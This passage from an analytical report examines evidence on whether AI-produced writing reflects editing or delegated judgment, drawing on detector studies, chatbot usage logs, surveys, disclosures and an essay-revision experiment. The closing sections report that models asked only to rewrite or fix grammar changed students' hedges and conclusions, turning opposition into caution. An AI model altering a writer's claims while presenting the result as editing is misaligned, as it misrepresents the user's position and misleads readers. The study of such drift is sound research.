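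The gap is probably real, and help with English is the most natural explanation, but this is far from proof that the help was limited to wording. A scientist who finds English difficult might write her discussion in Korean and have a model translate it, or she might give the model her results and ask it to write the discussion in English. The language barrier makes both options more attractive, but it also makes the second harder to check, because she is less likely to notice when a fluent paragraph claims slightly more than she would have.

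A language barrier doesn't account for all of the growth either. The share rose by more than eleven percentage points in English-speaking countries, and Liu and colleagues estimate that it rose about two points more in non-English-speaking countries, after allowing for differences between journals, subfields and papers. Some authors in English-speaking countries are immigrants writing in a second language, and a count by institution cannot identify them. But within those countries, the increase was also larger for papers whose corresponding authors were early in their careers or had fewer publications and citations. Inexperienced researchers may want help with phrasing, with what to say, or with both.

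Liang and colleagues found higher use in biology preprints from China and continental Europe than from North America and the United Kingdom, but in computer science the regions had reached similar levels by September 2024. Computer scientists seem to have reasons to use models that have little to do with where they learnt English. One may be to save time, since the estimated share of AI text was somewhat higher in abstracts by authors who had posted three or more preprints in a year (22.9% of sentences, against 20.0% for less prolific authors). A model can save an author time by polishing a draft, and more time by writing it.

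### Adoption by section

In a scientific paper, researchers describe what they did in the methods section and interpret the results in the discussion. Researchers who delegate their judgment to AI should therefore leave more signs of AI text in the discussion than in the methods, while those who use AI to translate a whole paper should leave them in every section.

Model use in methods sections is some evidence of editing. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that by December 2025, 54% of methods sections contained some sign of model use. Details such as how many mice a laboratory used or how long it kept its samples frozen came from the authors, unless the model made them up. The model may have filled in some standard description, but most model use in these sections probably helps turn the authors' own record into prose.

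The differences between sections fit the editing reading less well. Among passages of equal length, signs of model use appeared in 68% of those from discussions, 67% from abstracts, 59% from introductions, 46% from results and 32% from methods. Liang and colleagues found a similar order in computer science, with more model text in abstracts, introductions and conclusions than in methods and experiments sections.

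The high figure for abstracts is easy to reconcile with editing, or at least with use that delegates little judgment. An abstract summarises an existing paper, so the model can condense claims already made and the author can check the result, though someone still has to choose what to leave out. Introductions and discussions also need more fluent prose than a list of procedures, and an author who struggles with English would want help there first. The methods figure may be low partly because the writing is so formulaic that a model has little to change and few places to add the words it tends to overuse.

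Model use is more than twice as high in discussion sections as in methods sections. Authors use discussions to interpret their findings, deal with rival explanations and decide how strongly to state a conclusion. If authors mainly used models to translate complete drafts, the two sections should differ less than they do, unless the formulaic style of methods sections hides much of the translation. Selective polishing of the most demanding prose would explain the figures well, but so would authors writing up the experiment themselves and asking a model to interpret the results.

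## Telling edited text from generated text

A yes-or-no detector can't help decide between the two readings if it flags edited text as readily as generated text. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested how often this happens. They took 300 human texts that predate the wide use of language models and had five models polish each one in eleven ways. Some requests named a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and others named a share of the words to change, from 1% to 75%. They dropped versions whose meaning had drifted too far and ran twelve detectors on the remaining collection of about 14,700 polished texts, called APT-Eval.

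Most of the detectors wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched originals as AI-written. After minimal polishing by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate was between 10% and 75%, depending on the detector. Among commercial products, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65% after extremely minor edits by Llama 2, an older and smaller model.

Heavier polishing often made little difference to how many texts a detector flagged. One widely used detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% with major polishing. Another flagged 10.1% of texts when Saha and Feizi asked for changes to 1% of the words, and 9.6% when they asked for changes to 75%.

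The effect can be larger in other languages. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, found that the commercial detector Originality.AI wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles. When they asked either of two models to polish 10% of each article, the detector flagged 88%. A detector like this could flag a very large share of documents by people who had used a model only to tidy their prose.

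### Two kinds of mixed text

One response is to look for mixtures instead of classifying text as either human or machine. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In *heterogeneous* mixed text, each passage has a single author. The library manager might write a paragraph about visitor figures and ask a model to write the next one, about staff hours. In *homogeneous* mixed text, a model rewrites human ideas throughout. If the manager writes both paragraphs and has the model rephrase them, every sentence contains her ideas in the model's wording, so labeling any of them simply "human" or "machine" would be wrong.

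Some detectors handle heterogeneous text by labelling it piece by piece. *SenFlow* (2026), for example, labels each sentence of a document as human or machine. This approach could catch a scientist who lets a model write only the paragraph on what her results mean. But it might well label that paragraph the same way if she had written it in rough English and asked the model to smooth it. The editing reading mostly describes homogeneous text, which needs a different kind of measurement.

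### How EditLens grades an edit

EditLens is a detector that estimates how much a model has edited a text. Three of its four authors worked at Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector, so they had a commercial interest in showing that such estimates work.

The researchers started with human-written reviews, stories, news reports and educational web pages from before 2022. For each text, they had a model generate a counterpart from scratch. They also had models edit the human texts, drawing on 303 prompts that ranged from "Fix any grammatical mistakes in this text" to "Can you fix the problems with my argument?"

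Next they measured how far each edited text had moved from its draft, in two ways. One uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine distance* between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Thai and colleagues treated a distance of up to 0.03 as no edit and a distance of 0.15 or more as full AI generation. Between those limits they rescaled the distance *d*:

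edit magnitude = (*d* − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

A distance of 0.09 therefore gives an edit magnitude of 0.5.

The other measure, *soft n-grams*, counts how many short phrases in the edited text have a close match in meaning somewhere in the draft. If 30 of 40 phrases match, the overlap is 0.75 and the amount of editing is 0.25, before a similar rescaling.

Both measures require the draft, which readers of a published text almost never have. Thai and colleagues therefore trained a language model to predict edit magnitude from the final text alone. At best, such a model can give the average edit magnitude over all drafts that might have led to that text.

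Thai and colleagues checked whether the measures matched human perception by asking three people who read a lot of AI text to compare 100 pairs of edited versions and choose the one with more AI editing. They then treated each measure as a fourth judge and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when everyone agrees. Alpha was 0.67 for cosine distance and 0.66 for soft n-grams, which is decent agreement on a task where people often can't tell which version has more AI editing.

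EditLens did well on the researchers' own test texts. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's labels for a class that are correct with the share of texts in that class that it finds. When sorting texts into human, edited and generated, EditLens had an average F1 of 90.4%, against 72.7% for GPTZero and 69.5% for Pangram's earlier detector. The gap was widest for edited text, where EditLens scored 86.8%, GPTZero 50.9% and the earlier Pangram detector 43.2%. EditLens scored 94.1% at separating generated text from everything else. Its three-class average fell to 86.6% on emails, which were missing from its training data, and to 85.0% on text from an unfamiliar model.

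On APT-Eval, EditLens scores also rose with the amount of polishing. They correlated at 0.80 with Levenshtein distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and at 0.78 with Jaccard distance, which compares the sets of words in the two texts. The correlation with similarity of meaning was weaker, at −0.61 (negative because more editing leaves less similarity). This may be partly because Saha and Feizi had excluded from APT-Eval the texts whose meaning changed most. Even so, these results are better evidence that EditLens tracks changes in wording than that it tracks changes in what a text claims.

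EditLens's broad definition of an edit is the bigger difficulty for settling the dispute between the two readings. Its training prompts include "Share what experts think or what research shows" and "Please add more details to make my argument better". On the five levels of help, these are requests for content, and perhaps for argument. An essay that EditLens correctly classes as edited may therefore rest on evidence its author didn't know about.

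Soft n-grams also miss deletions, because every remaining phrase still has a match in the draft. If a model cut the library manager's proposal to close on Sundays and left the rest of her memo alone, this measure would show no editing.

### The traces that editing and generation leave

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that edited text differs in kind from generated text. If it were just a diluted form of generated text, a heavy edit would be hard to tell from a full generation. They compared about 45,000 human and generated texts with 273,420 edited ones, using 14 simple features of style such as sentence length and punctuation.

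Three of the features matter most here. *Lexical diversity* is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. *Entropy* is high when a text uses many words about equally often and low when it relies on a few. *Lexical density* is the share of words that carry content, such as "library" or "close", rather than words like "the" and "of".

Generated texts had much higher lexical diversity than human ones, by about two standard deviations, and higher entropy, by about one. Edited texts were only slightly more diverse than their own drafts and had slightly lower entropy, but their lexical density fell in almost every case. Shan and colleagues divided the average change in each feature by how much the change varied from text to text, which gave +0.24 for diversity, −0.28 for entropy and −3.10 for lexical density. The last figure means that the fall was very consistent,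 though not necessarily large.

They then tested how well these features could separate pairs of groups, and compared the features with two versions of EditLens. They report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a method correctly ranks two texts picked at random, one from each group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Human vs generated | Edited vs generated | Human vs edited |
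|---|---|---|---|
| 14 style features | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| EditLens, smaller version | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| EditLens, larger version | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Style features and larger EditLens combined | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

EditLens was good at detecting that a model had edited or generated a text, but less good at telling which. This may be partly because its training gave the heaviest edits the same top score as generated text. The style features were better at telling edited text from generated text than at detecting that a model had been involved. Combining the two gave good results on all three comparisons, so it looks possible to estimate separately how much of a collection models edited and how much they generated.

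However, the style features had an advantage because Shan and colleagues trained that classifier on texts from the same collection they used to test it. The pattern also depends on the model. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy when it edited, while the other two editors lowered it, and the text it generated was much harder to distinguish from human writing.

"Generated" is a loose category in this study too. One sample prompt for generated text is an instruction to rephrase the abstract of a physics paper, and another is a request for an article based on listed steps for folding a paper butterfly. In both cases people supplied the content. A classifier that separates these texts from edited ones has learnt to recognise how a model writes when it composes freely, not whether the model supplied the ideas.

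EditLens has performed unevenly in tests on other collections of text. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, measured AUCs between 0.31 and 0.75 for EditLens on 16 sets of human and machine text, some in other languages or containing attempts to evade detection. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, got far better results from a version of EditLens in 19 tests, where it caught 82% of fully generated documents on average and wrongly flagged 0.2% of human ones. EditLens should probably be tested on any new kind of text before it is used there.

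### Scope and intensity

A single score for a whole text also conceals where the editing happened. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, split edit magnitude into two parts. *Scope* is the share of words that AI editing affected, and *intensity* is how large the changes to those words were on average. The overall magnitude is their product:

magnitude = scope × intensity

Suppose a model lightly rephrases 60% of the library memo, with an average intensity of 0.2. The magnitude is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the model instead rewrites only the closing recommendation, it might affect 15% of the words with an intensity of 0.8, which also gives 0.12. The board should care far more about the rewritten recommendation.

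To train their detector, Bao and colleagues matched the words of each edited text with the words of its draft and gave each word an edit intensity score. An unchanged word counts as no edit, a replaced word scores higher the further its meaning in context is from the original, and an inserted word gets the maximum score of 1. Like EditLens, the detector needs only the final text. Given one edited and one unedited word at random, it gives the edited word the higher score 88.5% of the time.

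On APT-Eval, requests for heavier polishing mostly increased scope, while intensity stayed fairly steady. Among the ready-made edits offered by the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" changed little, "Make it more detailed" produced one of the largest increases in scope, and "Paraphrase it" mainly raised intensity.

The detector hardly reacted to ordinary human revision. When people revised their own argumentative essays, the average magnitude stayed at about 0.011, but AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594. This is useful because a detector that reacted to any rewriting would penalise people for revising their own prose.

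Word-level scores could help an investigator find the passages most worth asking an author about. But they measure the size of a change, and small changes can matter a great deal. Replacing the single word "will" with "may" in the manager's proposal would add very little to the magnitude, even if it persuaded the board that she was undecided. Deleted words get no score, because they don't appear in the final text. Bao and colleagues advise against using the scores as the sole basis for serious decisions about a person, because the scores don't establish with certainty who wrote a text.

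### Splitting real text into edited and generated

Commercial detectors have moved in the same direction. Pangram 4, released in 2026, classes a text as human, AI-assisted or AI. Rajendhran and colleagues found it very accurate when the ideas and words both came from a human or both came from AI. It caught 97.3% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged 0.3% of fully human ones.

The detector did much worse on edited text, at least with its three labels reduced to two. In one set of human essays, it flagged 54.6% after a model had made minor corrections and 94.3% after a model had rewritten them while keeping the content. This does not show how often the three-label version would call those essays AI-assisted, but it shows that a simple count of flags from a much newer detector can still include many texts that a model only edited.

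Large studies of real text have made little use of the grades. The Pew Research Center's headline figures for web pages combine substantially edited pages with generated ones. Rajendhran and colleagues drew a million web documents from WildAI, a collection that comes with Pangram's labels, but they discarded every document labelled as mixed because they couldn't tell whose ideas it contained. The editing interpretation is mainly about these mixed documents.

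A published split between edited and generated text would still be useful. If most of the AI text in a collection were lightly edited, that would support the editing reading. A large share of heavily edited or generated text would be harder to interpret, because faithful translations would probably also score near the top of the scale.

### Who wrote the words and who had the ideas

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, argue that the degree of AI involvement is a property of the writing process and can't be read directly from a detector's score. They prefer four classes, defined by what the person asked the model to do: purely human text, text that a model polished on the surface, text that it reorganised, and text that it developed from a brief idea or topic. They would credit the content of polished text to the human.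 For reorganised text, they suggest that the content might belong to the human and the structure to the AI. *D2C-Routing* (2026) goes further and labels the origin of a text's content separately from the origin of its expression.

Suppose a library manager writes three pages explaining why the library should close on Sundays, and asks a model to turn them into a formal board paper. The model replaces nearly every sentence. A detector that measures editing can give the paper a very high score, even though the proposal and every reason for it are hers.

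If she instead writes up a model's outline in her own words, without checking whether the case for closing is sound, the score could be close to zero even though she left the judgment to the model.

Rajendhran and colleagues tested close equivalents of both cases while developing IdeaLens, a detector meant to identify where a document's ideas came from, regardless of who wrote the words. They use a language model to reduce each document to an outline that gives each passage's role (such as an account of an event or an evaluation) and briefly describes its content. For training, they also paraphrase the outlines to remove the original wording. IdeaLens then learns to predict from the outline whether Pangram labelled the document human or AI. The method assumes that the words and ideas in each training document came from the same source.

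In an experiment similar to the manager's board paper example, models wrote documents from prompts that contained more and more of a human author's plan. When the prompt contained only the topic, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents. When it contained a full outline with an instruction to add nothing, IdeaLens flagged 6.8%, but Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4%.

Detectors gave different results on text that people wrote from a model's outline, as someone might write a memo. In one test, 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories in person from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the stories themselves. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of what they wrote, EditLens flagged none, and IdeaLens flagged 68%.

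| Source of the ideas | Writer of the words | Flagged by Pangram 4 | Flagged by IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Human, in a full outline | Model | 92.4% | 6.8% |
| Model, in an outline | Human | 8% | 68% |
| Model | Model | 100% | 96% |

The top row gives averages over 19 sets of tests, and the bottom row covers the 50 AI stories that supplied the outlines. Pangram's results match who wrote the words almost perfectly, so even an excellent detector's flag rate, whether high or low, is weak evidence about whether people still supply the ideas.

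IdeaLens is a promising attempt at the harder question, but its results need some caution. The full outlines in the prompts came from the same kind of procedure that IdeaLens uses to read a document, which probably makes human ideas easier to recover than they would be from untidy notes. There are also few stories, and following a plot is different from adopting an argument, such as a case for closing a library. IdeaLens tends to flag ideas that include numbers without enough context to check them, or that go beyond their evidence, but many people write that way without AI.

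Even a tool that could perfectly identify which ideas came from a model would not detect delegated judgment, because it would give the same result whether or not a manager had checked the model's proposal before adopting it.

In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied. Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the piece. He argued that what matters is whether it reflects the author's original argument, and that nobody could doubt it was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. In Goffman's terms, Gigot was saying Druckenmiller was still the principal.

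IdeaLens estimated a 98.3% probability that the ideas in Druckenmiller's piece came from AI. Rajendhran and colleagues present this as a prediction, not as direct evidence of how he wrote it. Gigot could still be right. Druckenmiller may have held the opinion for years and asked a model to find reasons for it, or he may have read the model's reasons closely and agreed. He may also have only skimmed them. The chat logs might show which of these happened, but Gigot didn't produce any.

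## How people use language models to write: logs, surveys and disclosures

A finished text seldom shows how much its author had worked out before opening a chatbot, but the chat log often does. OpenAI and Anthropic have published statistics on what people ask their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, to do. Other researchers have surveyed authors about how they use AI or counted statements disclosing its use.

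### What people ask ChatGPT to write

The ChatGPT logs appear to strongly support the view that AI-written text shows only editing. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI. Nobody on the team read the messages. A program removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

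Five of those categories count as writing, and together they made up 28.1% of all messages. Chatterji and colleagues report that about two-thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to modify the user's text rather than create something new. Harvard D3, a research institute, took this to mean that professionals typically use ChatGPT as a "sophisticated editor-in-chief" and less often to write for them.

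The two-thirds figure depends on how the researchers sorted the five categories. The examples in the table come from the instructions they gave the classifier.

| Category | Example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or critique | "Please shorten this paragraph." | Modifying the user's text |
| Translation | "Translate I love coding to German." | Modifying the user's text |
| Argument or summary generation | "Make an argument for why the national debt is important." | Modifying the user's text |
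| Personal writing or communication | "Compose an apology email to my boss." | New text |
| Fiction | "Write a poem about the sunset." | New text |

Argument or summary generation looks out of place among requests to modify text. The instructions define it as creating arguments or summaries "on topics not provided in detail by the user", and one example is a request for a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln, which gives ChatGPT nothing to modify.

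Without this category, modification falls to 54% of writing messages, with editing and critique accounting for 10.6% of all messages and translation for 4.5%. The other 46% of writing messages asked for new text. Such a slim majority no longer supports the idea that ChatGPT is mainly an editor. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study of public chatbot conversations, reuses the classifier with the same definition, so the problem could easily carry over to later figures.

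The classifier also makes mistakes. On 149 public messages, Chatterji and colleagues compared its choice of broad topic with the label that most human annotators chose. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56. The annotators agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.47. Separating broad topics, such as writing and technical help, may be easier than separating editing from drafting. If one in twelve of the messages labelled as editing or translation actually asked for new text, and no errors ran the other way, requests for new text would be in the majority.

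Even so, 46% would be far too high an estimate of delegated judgment. A user who requests an argument about the national debt does ask the model to supply the reasons, but may only be preparing for a debate. Someone who asks for a summary of the Book of Matthew, another of the examples, may only want to read the summary. The employee who wants an apology email has already decided to apologise.

The 54% isn't purely editing either. In one example of an editing request, the user provides a draft speech and asks for "enhancements", which could mean smoother sentences or a stronger argument.

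### Why messages are a poor guide to texts

Suppose 200 people each use ChatGPT for one memo. Half of them write a draft and send a single message asking for corrections. The other half ask for a complete memo and then send three more messages, asking ChatGPT to make it shorter, then more formal, then friendlier. A researcher who picks one message at random from each conversation will get an editing request from all 100 people in the first group and, on average, from 75 in the second. Editing requests would make up an average of 87.5% of the sample, although ChatGPT drafted half the memos.

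This could happen in the real data, because the classifier labels a conversation by its last message when it contains several kinds of request. "Make it more formal" may well count as editing even if ChatGPT had just written the draft. The text a user pastes in could also be another chatbot's output or a colleague's email.

Length causes a similar problem, because a message that produces a ten-page report counts the same as one that fixes a comma. But the logs can also overstate the role of models. Someone who asks for criticism of her draft and then rewrites it herself may use none of the model's words, and many generated drafts are probably never used outside the chat.

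Most of these messages have little to do with institutions, since 73% of ChatGPT messages on consumer plans were unrelated to work by June 2025. The sample excludes business and university plans, so it misses many people who write memos and reports for a living. Among the users whose occupations Chatterji and colleagues could identify, writing made up 52% of work-related messages from people in management and business.

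*An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that people who ask for new text are mostly dictating ideas they already have. It classified the queries that students sent to ChatGPT while writing, and the least common kind was a request to turn the student's own idea into text for the essay. Only ten students made one. Another student just pasted in the assignment.

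### Decisions outside the writing category

If a library manager asks ChatGPT whether to close on Sundays, her question would probably count as a request for practical guidance, not writing. A study of writing messages would therefore miss it, even though help with decisions like this matters most for gradual disempowerment.

Chatterji and colleagues also classify messages by what the user wants from ChatGPT. A message is "asking" if the user wants information or advice, "doing" if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, and "expressing" if the user wants neither. About 49% of all messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing, and asking grew faster than doing over the year. Among work messages, 56% were doing and 35% asking.

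They also matched work-related messages to a standard American list of job activities. "Making decisions and solving problems" was one of the two most common activities in every occupational group for which they could rank at least two, including managers, teachers, scientists and sales staff.

Chatterji and colleagues interpret these requests as decision support, in which ChatGPT advises people and makes them more productive at solving problems. That is reasonable for many requests. For example, a person who asks what to look for in a health plan still has to choose one. But the log usually ends with the advice, so the results show that people often seek help with decisions but don't show how often they let the model decide.

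### Directive and collaborative use

Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies conversations by how the user and the model divide the work. In September 2025, it reported that the share of "directive" conversations, in which users delegate complete tasks, had risen from 27% to 39%. The rise did not continue, so it is weaker evidence of a general move towards delegation than a sustained increase would have been.

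The earlier shift toward automation didn't continue. Using data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported in January that "automated" conversations, which include directive ones, had fallen by four percentage points to 45%. "Augmented" conversations, in which the person and the model collaborate, had risen by five points to 52%, and they reached 53% by February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Anthropic thinks new features such as file creation and persistent memory may have encouraged collaboration. If so, these shifts partly reflect changes to the product rather than changes in people's willingness to hand over their thinking.

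The distinction between delegated and collaborative conversations also doesn't match the one between delegating judgment and editing. A charity director who pastes in her Portuguese report and asks for an English version has delegated a complete task, but only the wording. A library manager who spends an hour discussing Sunday opening with Claude has had a collaborative conversation, but she may still leave it with a proposal she never assessed. Coding made up 36% of the September sample, so the totals are weak evidence about writing.

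In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced a classifier that labels what each conversation produces. It could separate reports from emails and computer programs, but separating edited reports from generated ones would also require a record of what the user supplied.

### Asking what to say

The clearest cases of delegation in any of the logs are people asking Claude what to say to someone and then apparently sending what it wrote. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest, from none to severe, for several kinds of potential disempowerment.

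Two of their measures are relevant to delegated judgment. One covers users who let the model decide what is right or wrong, and the other covers those who hand over actions or decisions that involve their values. Severe cases of each made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

When users handed over actions to a moderate or severe degree, the most common pattern was what Sharma and colleagues call complete scripting, in which Claude wrote a ready-to-send message and the user appeared to use it unchanged. Some users came back at every step of a courtship or quarrel to ask what to say next, and accepted the answer with "perfect" or "I'll send this". Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers. These users already had a recipient and usually a purpose, but they left both the content and the wording to the model.

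The low rates partly reflect a strict definition. A case counts as severe when someone hands over many decisions in different parts of life, or tells the model, "I only trust your ethical guidance". A manager who forwards one proposal without thinking about it would fall far short of that. The rates are also averages over all uses of Claude, and about 40% of the conversations concerned software. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three main measures (the third covers distorted beliefs about reality), compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

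Sharma and colleagues also looked for people who had acted against their own values, and found signs of this in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. Typically, someone had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The figure doesn't measure how often people send a model's words unchanged, because it leaves out those who were content with the message and those who regretted it but never told Claude. Many senders may have been content, since users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others.

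Such conversations may be becoming more common. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether users' behavior changed or the mix of people giving feedback did.

### What researchers say they do

Surveys can cover help that leaves no trace in a log. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) summarises several surveys of researchers, most of which found more editing than drafting. In a Springer Nature survey from early 2025, 28% of respondents had used AI tools to edit their work and 8% to generate a draft. The publisher Wiley found that 38% used them for proofreading and preparing papers for publication.

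The gap between proofreading and drafting varies a good deal between surveys. When Mohammadi and colleagues surveyed researchers in 20 countries in early 2024, 13% said they used ChatGPT to proofread drafts and 12.5% said they used it for initial drafting. Drafting with AI may also become more common, since a further 30% to 40% of researchers in the Springer Nature survey said they would consider using AI for the more substantial writing tasks.

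Gray found that the share of published papers with at least two words typical of language models rose 3.7-fold in engineering between 2016–22 and 2024, but only 1.3-fold in philosophy, history and law. Gray suggests that scholars in the humanities resist these tools because they argue through the text, whereas scientists often write mainly to present results. If that is right, the tools have spread fastest in fields where the wording matters least to the thinking, which fits the view that people use them for editing rather than to delegate judgment. Slow publication in the humanities may explain some of the gap, though mathematics is also slow to publish and had a high rate.

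As Gray reports them, these surveys separate editing from drafting but not drafting from deciding what to say. A biologist who gives the model her conclusions as notes and one who asks it what her results mean could both say that they used it for a first draft. Chatterji and colleagues add that there are reasons to expect bias in self-reports of AI use. Scientists are probably less willing to report that a model interpreted their data than that it corrected their punctuation, because interpreting data is part of their job.

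### What authors disclose

Authors describe their use of language models as editing much more often in disclosures than in surveys. Gray cites a 2024 study by Kousha of papers that acknowledge the use of ChatGPT or similar tools. About 80% of the disclosures mentioned proofreading or editing, and about 3.5% mentioned generating text.

| Source | Editing or proofreading | Drafting or generating text | Ratio |
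|---|---|---|---|
| Survey in 20 countries, early 2024 | 13% of researchers | 12.5% of researchers | About 1 to 1 |
| Springer Nature survey, early 2025 | 28% of researchers | 8% of researchers | 3.5 to 1 |
| Disclosures in published papers | About 80% of disclosures | About 3.5% of disclosures | About 23 to 1 |

Gray concludes that authors who disclose are more willing to mention innocuous uses than controversial ones. Publishers' rules strengthen this argument, because most publishers require authors to disclose text generation but not copy-editing. If authors followed these rules, text generation would make up a larger share of disclosed uses than of all uses, but it makes up a much smaller share.

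Part of the gap could exist even if researchers disclosed their use honestly. The sample of disclosures was small. A survey may count a researcher who once had a model draft a paragraph and threw it away, while a disclosure covers one finished paper. Editors might also reject more of the papers in which researchers disclose generated text. These explanations seem unlikely to account for the whole difference between 3.5 to 1 and 23 to 1, so disclosures probably understate drafting.

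The number of disclosures alone is weaker evidence of concealment. In Web of Science, which lists about 2.6 million articles from 2024, Gray found 1,551 with a disclosure. If authors used language models in 10% of the 2.6 million, roughly Gray's estimate, only about one in 170 of those articles included a disclosure. But the usual rules don't require authors to disclose that they used a model only for copy-editing, so a literature full of edited papers would contain very few disclosures even if every author were honest. The authors who do disclose are a tiny, self-selected group, so their statements are a poor guide to what everyone else did.

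Respondents to the Springer Nature survey said they had not disclosed about half of their AI use. Among doctoral students and early-career researchers, the undisclosed share was more than three-quarters. Some of this use was presumably copy-editing that needed no disclosure.

Authors' choice of words may be another sign of concealment. In spring 2024, newspapers and social media reported that "delve" and a few other words were typical of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta found that the publicised words soon became less common in new papers, while less famous ones, such as "crucial" and "additionally", kept becoming more common. Authors had evidently kept using the models but removed the words that people had learnt to notice. Gray suggests that some authors may have decided "delve" was bad style, and others may have wanted to hide their use of a model, but doesn't think the data can separate these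 motives.

Writers who delete telltale words to hide their use of a model may still have used it only for editing. Detectors often flag text that a model has only polished, so a Korean chemist who wrote every claim herself has good reason to delete "delve" before a reviewer sees it. The word counts can therefore be evidence that writers hide their use of a model, but not that they hide delegated judgment.

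Gray proposes that journals require a statement about AI use in every paper, including use for copy-editing, even when the authors used no tools. A missing statement would stand out, and many people who would leave out a disclosure are unwilling to lie in writing. The rule would give researchers a far more representative set of disclosures, though the disclosures would still miss any change of meaning that the authors had not noticed.

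## Whether polishing changes meaning, hedging and cultural voice

Researchers who say in a survey that they used a model for editing are describing what they asked for, which may differ from what the model did. The result counts as editing only if it keeps the writer's claims, hedges and conclusion. Checking this requires comparing the draft with the polished version, which researchers have begun to do.

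### What three models did to 86 essays

Abdulhai and colleagues claim that models change meaning even when asked only to fix grammar. They started with essays from 2021, before ChatGPT, when 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece on self-driving cars suitable for a local newspaper. An expert commented on every draft, covering everything from word choice to evidence and reasoning, and the students revised their work. The researchers later gave the same drafts to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's own.

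Each model worked under five instructions.

| Type of edit | What the researchers told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
| General | Revise the essay |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |

In one set of runs the models also received the expert's feedback, and in another they did not.

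Abdulhai and colleagues converted the essays into embeddings and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. The models' versions moved further and mostly in the same direction, into an area of the map that contained no human essays. Expansion and completion produced the largest shifts.

The vocabulary changed a lot too. The researchers scored how far the word frequencies in each revision diverged from those in the draft, with 0 meaning no change. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions with feedback averaged 0.476, and it distorted the essays least of the three models.

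Under the "minimal" instruction, models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the drop in pronouns as a move away from first-person writing, which matters when judging whose position a text states. A student who writes "I would not buy one" commits herself to a position, and that commitment is lost if a model changes the sentence to "some consumers may be reluctant".

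### How one conclusion changed

In a draft opposing self-driving cars, one student warned about hackers, cost and unpredictable machines, conceded that the cars could help disabled people, and concluded that they would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". When revising it, the student said more about hackers, cut a paragraph on the risks to disabled passengers and left the conclusion unchanged.

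Under the "minimal" instruction, GPT-5 mini kept the order of the argument and nearly all of its facts. But its closing paragraph began, "Overall, self-driving cars present serious trade-offs", and mentioned real benefits for certain groups. It kept the student's advice to improve ordinary cars, but presented this as wiser than rushing to replace every car on the road. A newspaper reader would take the draft as opposing self-driving cars and the edited version as urging caution.

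When asked simply to revise the essay, the same model added far more new material but kept the student's conclusion that the risks outweighed the advantages. In this case, at least, the amount of rewriting was a poor guide to whether the conclusion changed.

### What the expert feedback did

Abdulhai and colleagues describe their "minimal" edits as making only necessary corrections, but the instruction was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. A model that replaced most of the sentences therefore followed the instruction. The figures for adjectives and pronouns show the effect of asking for a rewrite, which many people do, but not the effect of asking for a light edit.

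Some of the content changes in the grammar runs may have been attempts to follow the expert's feedback, which dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that received this feedback with an instruction to revise for grammar had two conflicting requests. The vocabulary scores suggest that the feedback made a large difference. The ranges for the models in the table cover their average scores.

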